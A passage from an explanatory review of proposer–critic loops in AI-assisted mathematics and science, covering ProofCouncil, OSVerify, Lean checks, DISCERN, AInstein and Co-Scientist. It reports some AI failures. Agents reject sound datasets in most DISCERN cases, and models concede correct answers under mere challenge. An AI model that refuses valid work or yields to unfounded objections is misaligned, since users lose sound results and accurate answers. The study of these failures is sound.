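The First Proof test comes closer to showing this, because the organisers ran every system themselves and chose the problems and referees. The best result came from ProofCouncil, the system described in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026). Its proposer and critic both run on GPT-5.5 Pro and can execute code and search the web. The proposer keeps the proof, research notes and references in three separate files.

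The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, so it can check whether the proposer has dealt with its objections, but the loop clears this memory every three rounds. When the critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic reads it. ProofCouncil counts the problem as solved only if the fresh critic also accepts it and the proposer has declared the proof ready. Otherwise the exchange continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, cost or time.

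The proposer can also send questions to a "council" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, which each answer independently. It can have a separate agent run computations in mathematical software. In the logs Schmitt and colleagues examined from their earlier trials, each of these helpers was used in more than half of the rounds. Any advantage ProofCouncil has over a single query could therefore come from the helpers as well as from the critic.

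The table gives the official results. Passes are solutions that the First Proof editors rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Problems passed, of 10 | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| One query per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

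Schmitt and colleagues report a larger lead over the single query, 6 problems to 4, because they leave out problem 6. Repeated errors from OpenAI's servers prevented ProofCouncil from submitting an answer to that problem. The single query solved it, so leaving it out lowers the single query's score from 5 of 10 to 4 of 9. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) instead keeps problem 6 in ProofCouncil's total despite the missing answer. Abouzaid and colleagues consider it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the problem without the server errors, which would have made the score 7 to 5.

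ProofCouncil used far more compute than the single query. It cost about $350 for each of the nine problems it answered, while the single query cost about $12. For the same money, a developer could have bought about 30 independent attempts at each problem. A simple majority vote doesn't work for proofs, so a fair baseline would also need a critic, but only to select a proof, not to guide revisions.

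The UCLA system cost about 41 times as much as the single queries to the same model and passed the same five problems, so spending more on a model doesn't guarantee more solutions. Because each system was run only once, a lead of one or two problems could also be partly luck.

On the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered, it passed every problem that the single query passed, plus two more. One of those two was about a stochastic differential equation, and three referees called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and its approach new. The single query's answer to the same problem looked complete but failed at one crucial step, where it cited a theorem as if the conclusion held everywhere. The conclusion holds only almost everywhere, meaning that exceptions can exist on a set of measure zero. A careful critic should catch this sort of error, but the two systems wrote their proofs independently,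 so the comparison can't show that ProofCouncil's critic caught it.

### What the ProofCouncil critics got right and wrong

Three of the ten problems show more directly what the critics did. On problem 10, about von Neumann algebras, the critic with memory accepted unfinished versions of the proof seven times, and a fresh critic rejected all seven. The fresh critic seems to have been right, since the referees later asked for major revisions and one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the proof.

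Seven rejections in a row are hard to explain by chance, but all of them concern one problem. The fresh critic also read a proof only after the other critic had accepted it, so we can't tell from the logs which was stricter in general. Song's reviews of code and tutorials showed little benefit from a fresh session. The results possibly differ because ProofCouncil's critic could spend up to three rounds on the same proof. Seeing the proposer respond to its objections may have made it too likely to accept the proof.

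On problem 8, in matroid theory, a wrong proof passed. Its central step relied on a supposed fact from the literature, for which it cited two works. According to the referees, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. They thought the fact was probably true, but proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions and decided to reject the proof.

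Schmitt and colleagues later showed the same proof to GPT-5.5 Pro in stages. Given the proof alone, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after reading the human solution, and after also reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved. The model underestimated the problem when working alone, and a critic of a new proof has no human solution to consult.

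The opposite happened on problem 3, which asks for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds. The critic rejected the proof at every stage, while all three referees recommended only minor revisions. ProofCouncil's answer was incomplete because it settled only some of the probabilities below 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem hadn't settled all of them either. The critic may have rejected the proof because it was incomplete, while the referees gave credit for what it did establish, part of which was new. If ProofCouncil had submitted only proofs that its critic accepted, it would not have passed this problem.

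These cases are too few to estimate a detection or false alarm rate, but they show why a developer should keep each critic's verdicts and reasons. In a run described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), three models reviewed a wrong proof. Two rejected it for mathematical reasons, but the third returned only a software error. The system stored the error as a rejection, so its records looked as if three critics had independently found the proof wrong. The system would also record a rejection if the software failed on a correct proof.

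### ProofCouncil on problems from working mathematicians

Schmitt and colleagues also collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and asked the people who had submitted them to assess ProofCouncil's answers. They received 21 responses:

| Researcher's assessment | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, awaiting verification | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
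| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem | 2 |

No researcher reported a false proof among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem. This is encouraging, because in the First Proof test even leading models claimed complete proofs that were wrong. But six answers had received no feedback, and software errors left three problems without an answer. Schmitt and colleagues also used the feedback to change the prompts and fix bugs between runs, so the results do not measure one fixed system. They had no single-query baseline on these problems.

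In the two cases where ProofCouncil solved an easier problem than the researcher intended, the critic was unlikely to catch the mistake because it used the same interpretation of the question as the proposer, and the proof was correct under that interpretation. Someone who knew what the researcher had meant had to point out the mistake.

The logs contain some evidence that repeated criticism helped. Schmitt and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro estimate how much progress each round made, and on some problems the solution seemed to emerge only after several rounds. On others, the proposer kept patching the same flaw without getting closer to a proof. Both observations depend on a model's reading of the logs, and the researchers advise caution. They suggest running several exchanges in parallel, which might let the system try different approaches but would cost more than the $213 per problem they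 recorded.

### Another ten problems with newer models

First Proof repeated its test in October 2026 with new problems and newer models. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36 (First Proof, 2026). The loop again led by two problems, and this time it cost about 52 times as much. Referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's answers and four of Astra's.

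ProofCouncil and the baseline differed in their models as well as in the loop. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra Pro among ProofCouncil's models, along with models from Anthropic and Google, while the baseline was GPT-6 Astra. If Astra Pro is stronger than Astra, that may explain some of ProofCouncil's lead.

Another system, MerLean, ran on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and passed four problems, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra did alone, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The new scoring rules gave negative marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing, so MerLean may have withheld some answers. Still, the result does not support the idea that building a more complex system around a strong model always helps. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the two First Proof rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

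### How OSVerify limits false alarms

The critics discussed so far mainly help a proposer reach a correct proof. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider the case where models produce more proofs than experts can read. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so wrongly rejecting one could mean losing a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the false alarm rate, for example at 5%, and look for the critic with the highest detection rate within that limit, an approach they call *one-sided verification*.

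Overall accuracy would be a poor target here. If only 5% of proofs are right, a critic that rejects everything is 95% accurate and useless. The one-sided target relates more directly to the experts' workload. In the earlier notation, *p* is the share of proofs that are right, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. A share *p*(1 − *f*) of all proofs are right and pass, while a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) are wrong and pass. For every correct proof that reaches the experts, they therefore have to read an average of

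*1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / [p(1 − f)]*

proofs. With *p* and *f* fixed, the only way to reduce this number is to detect more of the wrong proofs.

Nie and colleagues' own critic, OSVerify, separates the search for possible errors from the decision about whether they matter:

1. A model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. It always has the full problem and proof available, but concentrates on one part at a time.
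2. For each alleged error, a second component, the validator, reads the problem, the proof and that one allegation. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The validator repeats this judgement 16 times for each allegation. The share of "serious" verdicts is the allegation's score.
4. The proof's score is the highest score of any allegation against it. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold chosen to keep the false alarm rate within the limit.

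Taking the highest score makes sense because one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof. However, it also means that each additional false allegation makes a correct proof more likely to be rejected. If a correct proof receives ten false allegations and the validator independently has a 1% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the proof has about a 10% chance of rejection. Raising many doubtful points is therefore safe only if the validator is very reliable.

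Separate validation is based on the idea that checking a specific allegation is easier than finding an error somewhere in a long proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on research proofs from First Proof. They measured how often the same model gave a wrong item a higher rejection score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging single allegations. The 0.90 score covers only errors that the search has already found, so it doesn't measure how well OSVerify judges whole proofs. But it is consistent with the result on problem 8, where GPT-5.5 Pro recognised the missing argument after the referees had pointed it out.

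### OSVerify's measured error rates

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote in which the same model judged the whole proof 16 times. They used weaker models to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the critic to solve reliably. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. Putnam100 contains solutions to university competition problems, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions that experts have marked step by step, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems.

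| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, vote | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, vote | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

OSVerify detected more wrong proofs than the vote in every comparison, though the gain was small for GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify. It also makes many more model calls than a vote of 16, so the table alone doesn't show that the design is better. Nie and colleagues also compared the two methods on FirstProof-Eval, using gpt-oss-120b and giving each method the same number of tokens. OSVerify did better at every token budget they tried, and adding more votes to the voting method eventually stopped helping.

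If 10% of research proofs were right, experts without a filter would have to read ten proofs for each correct one. With gpt-oss-120b's detection rates on FirstProof-Eval and a false alarm rate of 5%, the vote would reduce this to about 7.1 and OSVerify to about 5.0. That would save experts a lot of work, but four out of five proofs that pass OSVerify would still be wrong.

The figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured detection. On new proofs, the false alarm rate might rise above 5%. Results were also unstable under the strictest limit, which allowed no correct proofs to be rejected. Under that limit, OSVerify's detection rate with GPT-5 mini on FirstProof-Eval was 33.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points over repeated resampling.

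Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its right answers are official solutions while its wrong answers come from language models, so a critic might partly tell them apart by writing style. This could have inflated the trained validator's score of 89.6%, since its training data included other Putnam solutions the team had collected. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the right and wrong answers, training did not improve the score.

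### Checking steps and checking the critic

OSVerify is one of several methods that divide a proof into smaller pieces. Others check individual reasoning steps or self-contained blocks, and *pessimistic verification* rejects a proof if any one of several judgements is negative. Such strict rules help catch isolated mistakes, but they can also raise false alarms. A step may look unjustified when the critic can't see the earlier assumption that supports it. Nie and colleagues keep the whole proof in view for this reason.

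Adding the separate validator also helped other critics. On Hard2Verify, with a 5% limit on false alarms, a debate-based critic detected 78.8% of wrong solutions with simple voting and 84.6% with the validator. A critic that checks proofs block by block improved from 89.6% to 94.4% under the same limit, and from 0% to 92.6% when no false alarms were allowed. At least on this test, the block-by-block critic seems to have found real errors even without the validator, but it also reported enough false ones to make a strict threshold useless.

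Developers can also train a critic to be more reliable. Nie and colleagues trained only the validator. They used every allegation against a correct proof as an example of one to dismiss. For wrong proofs, they gave an untrained validator the reference solution and had it judge each allegation five times. They kept the allegation as an example of a serious error if at least three of the five judgements agreed. Training therefore depends on reference solutions, but the trained validator has to work without them.

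DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a verifier to identify problems in proofs and checks the verifier itself during training. This check guards against a verifier that gives a wrong proof the right grade for a made-up reason. Such a verifier might look accurate on a test but still be harmful in a loop, because the proposer would revise the wrong part of the proof. OSVerify's validator instead examines every allegation each time the system reviews a proof.

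### Surviving criticism does not certify a proof

If a critic finds a real error, the proof is wrong as written. If it finds none, that is useful but far from conclusive evidence that the proof is right, because the critic may have missed an error. With OSVerify's figures for research proofs, a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is right by 0.95/0.42, or about 2.3.

Nie and colleagues report that a draft paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, contained a mistake that its human authors and 12 rounds of review by recent Claude and GPT models had missed. OSVerify then found it. When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, repeated clean reviews are weaker evidence that a proof is correct than the same number of independent reviews would be.

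Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 preprints in which OpenAI claimed to solve important mathematical problems. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision. The researchers don't say how many false allegations OSVerify made.

The same system has helped produce correct proofs. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify as the critic for Rethlas, and the combination proved three open statements related to the Langlands programme, a large project connecting number theory and geometry. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and human experts then confirmed them. The paper doesn't report how many other problems the combination attempted or how many wrong proofs OSVerify passed, so we can't tell from these successes how often the proofs it passes are correct.

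### What formal proof checkers add

A formal proof checker can certify a proof's reasoning, which a model critic cannot do. In Lean, a widely used example, a person or model writes the definitions, statement and proof in a formal language, and a small, trusted program checks every inference mechanically. If the program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. Lean rejects vague steps, so the critic no longer has to decide whether they are good enough.

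Translating research mathematics into a formal language used to be very laborious, but AI systems now do much of the work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal statements of 50 theorems from this leading journal. By 2 October 2026, a system called Axiom Prover had supplied accepted formal proofs of 40 of them.

The checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. If the formal version leaves out the requirement that *p* is prime, it means only that infinitely many numbers are two less than a prime. This is easy to prove, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would remain open.

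Even careful people often make mistakes in formal statements. Humans had already reviewed the 50 statements from the *Annals*, but audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. In seven other cases, the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Another collection, FormalConjectures, contains 3,604 formal statements and has had 511 corrections of this kind.

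The wording of a formal statement matters more for larger claims. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Liu reports that mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the informal one. Rerunning the checker could not have settled the dispute, because it only verifies the proof of the formal statement.

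A formal check may also cover only part of a result. ProofCouncil worked on a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how small a certain set built from *n* whole numbers can be. It showed that the minimum size, *h*(*n*), is at most *n*^½ · exp(*C*√log *n*) for some constant *C*. Combined with a known lower bound, this means that *h*(*n*) grows roughly like the square root of *n*. The Lean version proves this growth rate but not the more precise upper bound, which still depends on the written proof. Schmitt and colleagues say so clearly, but a reader who saw only that the result had "a Lean proof" could easily assume that it covered the upper bound too.

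Model critics can still be useful alongside a formal checker because they can compare the formal statement, which is often much shorter than the proof, with the original question. In the *Annals* audits, models caught 11 mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But the critic needs to see the original question and interpret it independently. If it adopts the proposer's interpretation, as ProofCouncil's critic did on two problems, both the critic and the proof checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

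## Do the loops improve hypotheses and research reports?

A specialist can check a proof by reading it, but a new hypothesis about how a drug damages the liver usually needs an experiment. The loop ends long before anyone runs that experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the final hypothesis is true. Researchers have instead measured how much critique changes a hypothesis, how models or experts rate the result, whether it matches a known discovery and, in a few cases, what happens in the laboratory. Critique changes hypotheses a lot, but in the largest comparison of scores with and without a loop, the loop raised scores by only 2% to 4%. None of these studies tests whether hypotheses are more often true after critique.

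### How much critique changes a hypothesis

Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Johns Hopkins University and the drug company Merck, measured the change in four proprietary cases in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*. Each case was an unexpected experimental finding, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed several explanations in the form of causal chains. A chain might start with a drug blocking a receptor and lead through several biological steps to the finding. A critic running on the same model challenged the chains, and the proposer replied or revised them.

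For each case, the researchers started every run from the same five hypotheses, with no critique, up to one round of critique, or up to five rounds. They repeated each setting five times, for 60 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared matching hypotheses from different runs and labeled each pair as describing the same mechanism or different ones. It was not shown how much critique either hypothesis had received. The *divergence* between two runs is the share of pairs with different mechanisms.

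Some divergence would occur anyway, because a model can give different outputs when it runs twice on the same input. Byun and colleagues therefore subtracted the average divergence between runs with the same number of rounds:

*extra divergence = divergence between two settings − average divergence within those settings*

| Case | Reruns, no critique | Reruns, one round | Reruns, five rounds | Extra divergence, none to one (points) | Extra divergence, one to five (points) |
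|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 58% | 63% | 35.4 | −4.0 |
| B | 0% | 76% | 72% | 40.1 | 7.3 |
| C | 0% | 59% | 57% | 38.3 | 2.1 |
| D | 0% | 75% | 71% | 24.2 | −0.1 |

On average, the first round added 34.5 percentage points of divergence. Going from one round to five added another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55). The pattern was the same when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 made the comparisons.

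The rerun columns may be more informative than the headline result. Without critique, repeated runs always ended with the same mechanisms. After one round of critique, two runs that started from identical hypotheses disagreed on 58% to 76% of them. The published figures imply that hypotheses with and without critique differed in about 68% of pairs, while two sets that had each gone through one round differed in about 67%. Critique therefore changed most of the hypotheses, but it did not lead separate runs to the same revisions. If the critic had mostly found definite errors with one obvious correction, the reruns should have agreed more often. But several explanations may be equally defensible, so the disagreement doesn't show that the revisions were bad.

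In a separate check of the proposer's responses, Claude Opus 4.6 split the critiques into 332 demands and found that the proposer conceded 61% of them, meaning it withdrew, corrected or weakened its claim. It answered 27% with a reason or evidence, partly addressed 9% and ignored 3%. Opus was told not to consider which side was right, so giving in to a mistaken objection counted the same as accepting a valid one. Models often give up right answers when someone merely asks whether they are sure, so a high concession rate isn't reassuring by itself.

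Byun and colleagues had no biological ground truth to compare the hypotheses against, and they do not claim that critique improved them. Their results would look the same whether the first round corrected most of the serious errors or replaced sound mechanisms with worse ones.

The small effect of the later rounds also depends on what counts as a different mechanism. To test this, the researchers altered single steps in existing hypotheses. Opus called 83% of the pairs different when the first step had changed, but only 13% when a middle step had changed. Rounds two to five could therefore have corrected many middle steps without adding much to the measured divergence. Opus's judgments also depended on its instructions. It noticed only 38% of the changed first steps with no written criteria, but 96% with criteria that made it consider each part of the chain separately.

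### Conceding a point and revising well

Researchers can more easily judge whether a concession was justified when they control the evidence. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) built 203 life-science tasks from public datasets. In 22 of them, an agent receives a dossier of results and either proposes a hypothesis or explains why the evidence doesn't support one. Some dossiers contain results that contradict the agent's stated expectations. Three other models then criticise any hypothesis the agent proposes over three rounds. A judge model scores the outcome, partly on how well the agent responded to the criticism, and the researchers check the judge's assessment.

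Eight models submitted 94 hypotheses. DeepSeek V4 Pro conceded at least one point on 5 of its 12 hypotheses (41.7%), while Claude Opus 5 did so on only 1 of 17 (5.9%). Yet their scores for responding to criticism were close, at 78 and 73 out of 100. The samples are small, but they suggest that counting concessions is a poor way to measure how well a model revises.

One of DeepSeek's concessions led to a good revision. Its hypothesis relied on two chemical signals occurring together at the start of the gene *DUSP4*. The reviewers pointed out that one of the measurements covered a much wider region than the other, so the data did not show that the signals overlapped there. DeepSeek narrowed its claim and proposed an experiment to test for overlap. The final response scored 95.7.

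Agents can also recognise a problem without changing their conclusions enough. In a separate set of tasks, they analysed data that contained a trap, such as software settings unsuited to the measurement. The agents got full marks for recognising the problem in 425 analyses, but in 126 of these (29.6%) they got only half marks for reflecting it in their conclusions. A critic may therefore achieve little if it only gets the proposer to acknowledge an error.

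Every submitted hypothesis in DISCERN was reviewed, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison. The scores measure how well agents handled criticism, but they don't show whether review improved the hypotheses.

DISCERN also measured how often agents wrongly reject sound data. Each of the eight models received eight datasets with no planted defect, under the same instructions as for defective ones. The models accepted the data in only 19 of 64 cases (29.7%). GPT-6 Astra accepted one of its eight and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Astra's tendency to reject data had some benefit, since it also had the highest score for handling the datasets that did contain defects, 91 out of 100 compared with 84 for Opus.

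The agents were checking data themselves, not criticizing another model's claim. But an agent this suspicious could do real damage as the critic of a proposer that concedes most objections.

### Scores with and without a critic

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, tried to measure quality directly. Their system takes the abstract of a machine-learning paper and turns it into a problem statement that leaves out the solution. A proposer then writes its own solution, which two critics check in turn:

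1. The inner critic runs on the proposer's model. It scores the draft and accepts or rejects it, and the proposer revises until the inner critic accepts.
2. The outer critic, which can be a different model, then reads the draft without the prompts that led to it. If it rejects the draft, the proposer makes a new attempt using the feedback from both critics.

Each loop can run up to 20 times, but the median problem needed only five or six model calls in total.

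The researchers ran nine combinations of models on problems from 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The table shows how often a judge model considered the solution both feasible and complete.

| Proposer and inner critic | Outer critic: GPT-OSS-120B | Outer critic: Mistral-24B | Outer critic: Qwen-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-235B | 43.8% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
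| Mistral-24B | 34.6% | 31.2% | 34.8% |

Replacing the outer critic changed the success rate by less than five points, while replacing the proposer's model changed it by up to about 40. Using a different model as the critic had no clear advantage either, since GPT-OSS-120B did best when it filled both roles. But every combination included both critics, so the table can't show what either contributed. The inner critic also changed whenever the proposer did, so their effects can't be separated.

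Changing the judge affected the scores more than changing the outer critic. When Mishra and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge, the best combination's score rose from 74.1% to 84.1%, and the score for Qwen's solutions with the same outer critic rose from 43.8% to 67.0%. The two judges were GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-235B, which had also written many of the solutions. Whether either judge favoured its own solutions is hard to check because the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which judge gave which scores.

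Human experts also compared the outer critics, although the paper presents the result as a comparison of two models. Twenty machine-learning researchers judged pairs of solutions without knowing their source. In some pairs, GPT-OSS-120B had written both solutions and only the outer critic differed. The researchers had no significant preference on feasibility, originality or how well the solutions solved the problem. Excluding ties, they chose the solution reviewed by GPT-OSS-120B as more original in 67.9% of pairs, but there were few such pairs, so this could be chance (p = 0.09).

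Mishra and colleagues tested what the loop adds on ResearchPlanGen, a set of 2,645 research-planning problems, each with ten expert-written grading criteria. GPT-OSS-120B wrote each plan either in a single pass or in a loop where the critic made up its own criteria. The two better versions of the loop, one of which also showed the model 15 examples of real grading criteria, beat the single pass by 2% to 4%.

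When the researchers gave the proposer and the critic the actual grading criteria, the gain rose to between 22.6% and 26.1%. This suggests that the proposer could follow useful criticism and that the main difficulty was knowing what to criticise. On the machine-learning problems, the critic's own criteria covered about 70% of the actual grading criteria. Those it missed were mostly specific to the problem, such as a particular method the plan had to use. However, seeing the grading criteria also makes it easier to write a plan that scores well, so the larger gain doesn't necessarily mean better science.

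The evidence for the 2% to 4% gain has two other weaknesses. The loop used a median of three calls and the single pass used one, but there was no equal-compute baseline, such as choosing the best of three plans. GPT-OSS-120B also proposed, critiqued and judged the plans. On the biomedical problems, it judged that single-pass plans met 59.4% of the criteria, while a panel of other models judged that they met 38.7%. That difference is several times larger than the loop's effect.

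A smaller study, *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026), also included a version with only self-critique. It tested six arrangements for generating hypotheses about desalination and parliamentary deadlock, running each 30 times. Asking a model directly was among the weakest arrangements on most measures. The full system, with a separate critic, web search and eight rounds, was not generally better than having one model revise its own work. Self-critique had the highest rate of hypotheses that counted as both valid and novel. But a model rated feasibility, and a hypothesis counted as novel if its vocabulary differed enough from that of the simpler methods. The study also covered only two problems, so it is weak evidence for either arrangement.

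### What reviewers changed in AI-written papers

A critic can check more in a research report than in a hypothesis, such as whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol the broad area of societal problems that people can study with open data. The agent chose its own question, did the study and wrote the paper. GPT-6 Astra criticised the agent's five best candidate questions before the main study began. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the first draft with access to the code and records, and the agent had two hours to revise.

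Over five runs, the critic raised 119 points, and the agent fully or partly adopted 89. None of the points changed which question the agent chose, which is not very surprising because the instructions forbade the agent to pick or drop a question based on the critic's rankings. The criticism did change how the agent carried out every study. In one about crop diversity in Switzerland, the agent switched to farmers' own crop declarations because calibrating and validating the estimates with the same classified map would have hidden the map's errors. The reviewer later found a similar problem in the draft, which used the same declarations both as the truth and as the labels for the audit.

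The reviewer reran the calculations for all five drafts and reproduced the reported numbers, so its main objections were about interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.

The most serious objection was to a study of wetlands, in which the agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images would help match wetlands with similar water patterns. In a planned control, the agent shuffled these summaries, and the shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the change as a benefit. After the review, the paper said that the study had not established a benefit. The revised claim fits the study's evidence better, which makes this the clearest improvement in any of the studies discussed here.

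The agent adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings fully and the other 11 partly. As with the concessions to Byun and colleagues' critic, this agreement doesn't show that every finding was right. Nobody reviewed the final versions, and Fujimura did no runs without a critic or reviewer. Opus 5.5 did the reviews and, under Fujimura's direction, also drafted the paper that reports what they achieved.

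Two other models then scored the final papers on a ten-point scale. Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. Both rated the papers at or near workshop level and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. They didn't score the first drafts, so their scores don't show whether the revisions helped.

The developers of The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers written by the system for ordinary peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. As Fujimura notes, the developers chose the most promising outputs to submit, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical paper. An independent evaluation of the earlier AI Scientist found weak literature reviews and frequent failures in its experiments. Neither the workshop result nor this evaluation isolates the effect of critique.

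Reviewers who see only the paper may also miss much of what went wrong. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, whose work Fujimura cites, found that problems such as data leakage and selective reporting were far easier to detect from logs and code than from the finished paper.

### Tournaments and laboratory tests

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), uses criticism to rank hypotheses as well as improve them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a set of Gemini-based agents that repeatedly generate, debate and develop hypotheses. Meares (2026) writes in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* that one agent acts as a peer reviewer.

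The ranking comes from a tournament in which two hypotheses at a time compete in a scientific debate. As in chess, each hypothesis has an Elo rating that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. On the usual chess scale, the chance that a hypothesis with rating *A* beats one with rating *B* is

*1 / [1 + 10^((B − A)/400)]*

A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76% of its debates. But the formula only predicts the outcomes of debates. If the judge tends to prefer detailed and confident explanations, a longer tournament will measure that preference more precisely without making the winners more likely to be true.

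Checking whether the ratings mean more than this requires comparing them with results from outside the tournament. The comparison could use test questions with known answers, but laboratory results are more relevant because a judge that can recognise a correct exam answer may not recognise a correct new hypothesis.

Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three biomedical case studies:

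- Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Some killed leukaemia cells selectively in laboratory tests, at concentrations that doctors could realistically use.
- It suggested new targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Some showed activity against fibrosis in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory.
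- It proposed a mechanism by which bacteria transfer genes involved in antibiotic resistance. Collaborators at Imperial College had already discovered the mechanism but had not yet published it.

The first two involved new experiments, while the third was a rediscovery. All three are impressive, but laboratory activity is still far from a treatment, and the researchers themselves call for rigorous preclinical and clinical testing (Nature Asia, 2026).

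Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, similarly ranks its ideas by having a model compare them in pairs. It proposed drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested follow-up experiments that identified possible new drug targets. Its proposals also need preclinical and clinical tests.

These successes don't show how much the critique contributed. The underlying models, the literature the agents used and the scientists who worked with the agents could all have helped. A better test would also include some hypotheses that the tournament had ranked poorly and some that had never been critiqued. If these did equally well in the laboratory, the critique and ranking would have added nothing.

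### Comparing the evidence when the truth is unknown

| Evidence | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model ratings | A model prefers the output or thinks it meets given criteria | The judge may share the proposer's mistakes or reward its style |
| Expert ratings | Specialists find the proposal sound, useful or original | Experts disagree, and a convincing plan may fail in practice |
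| Rediscovery | The system reached a result that others found independently | The model may have read about it, and a mismatch proves little |
| New experiments | The hypothesis survived a test that it could have failed | Tests are slow and expensive, so researchers run few of them |

The experts in the AInstein study also compared the system's solutions with the published ones. Excluding ties, they judged the AI solution better at solving the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and more original in 65.2%. Feasibility did not differ significantly. But agreement between experts was only fair (κ = 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and it was lowest on whether a solution solved the problem. Nobody had implemented the AI solutions, whereas the published ones came from completed research.

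Research proposals can look better than they turn out to be. In earlier work by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, though slightly less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas, the AI ideas lost their advantage. Critique that makes a proposal more persuasive could therefore raise its expert rating without making it more likely to work.

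Rediscovery avoids this problem because somebody has already done the research. In AInstein, the best combination matched the published approach on 19.1% of problems. In one match, a memory system for hierarchical data, two proposers independently arrived at the published idea of using curved, hyperbolic space. But the judge accepted solutions to 74.1% of problems, so on about 55% of problems the accepted approach differed from the published one. Some of these approaches may be good alternatives and others may not work, and comparing them with the published approach doesn't show which.

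A match is more convincing when the model could not have seen the answer. As far as Mishra and colleagues know, the ICLR 2025 papers came out after the models' training data was collected, but the team acknowledges that some may have been available earlier. The resistance mechanism that Co-Scientist proposed was unpublished, so the system is less likely to have simply recalled it, though earlier papers on related mechanisms could still have helped it reach the idea.

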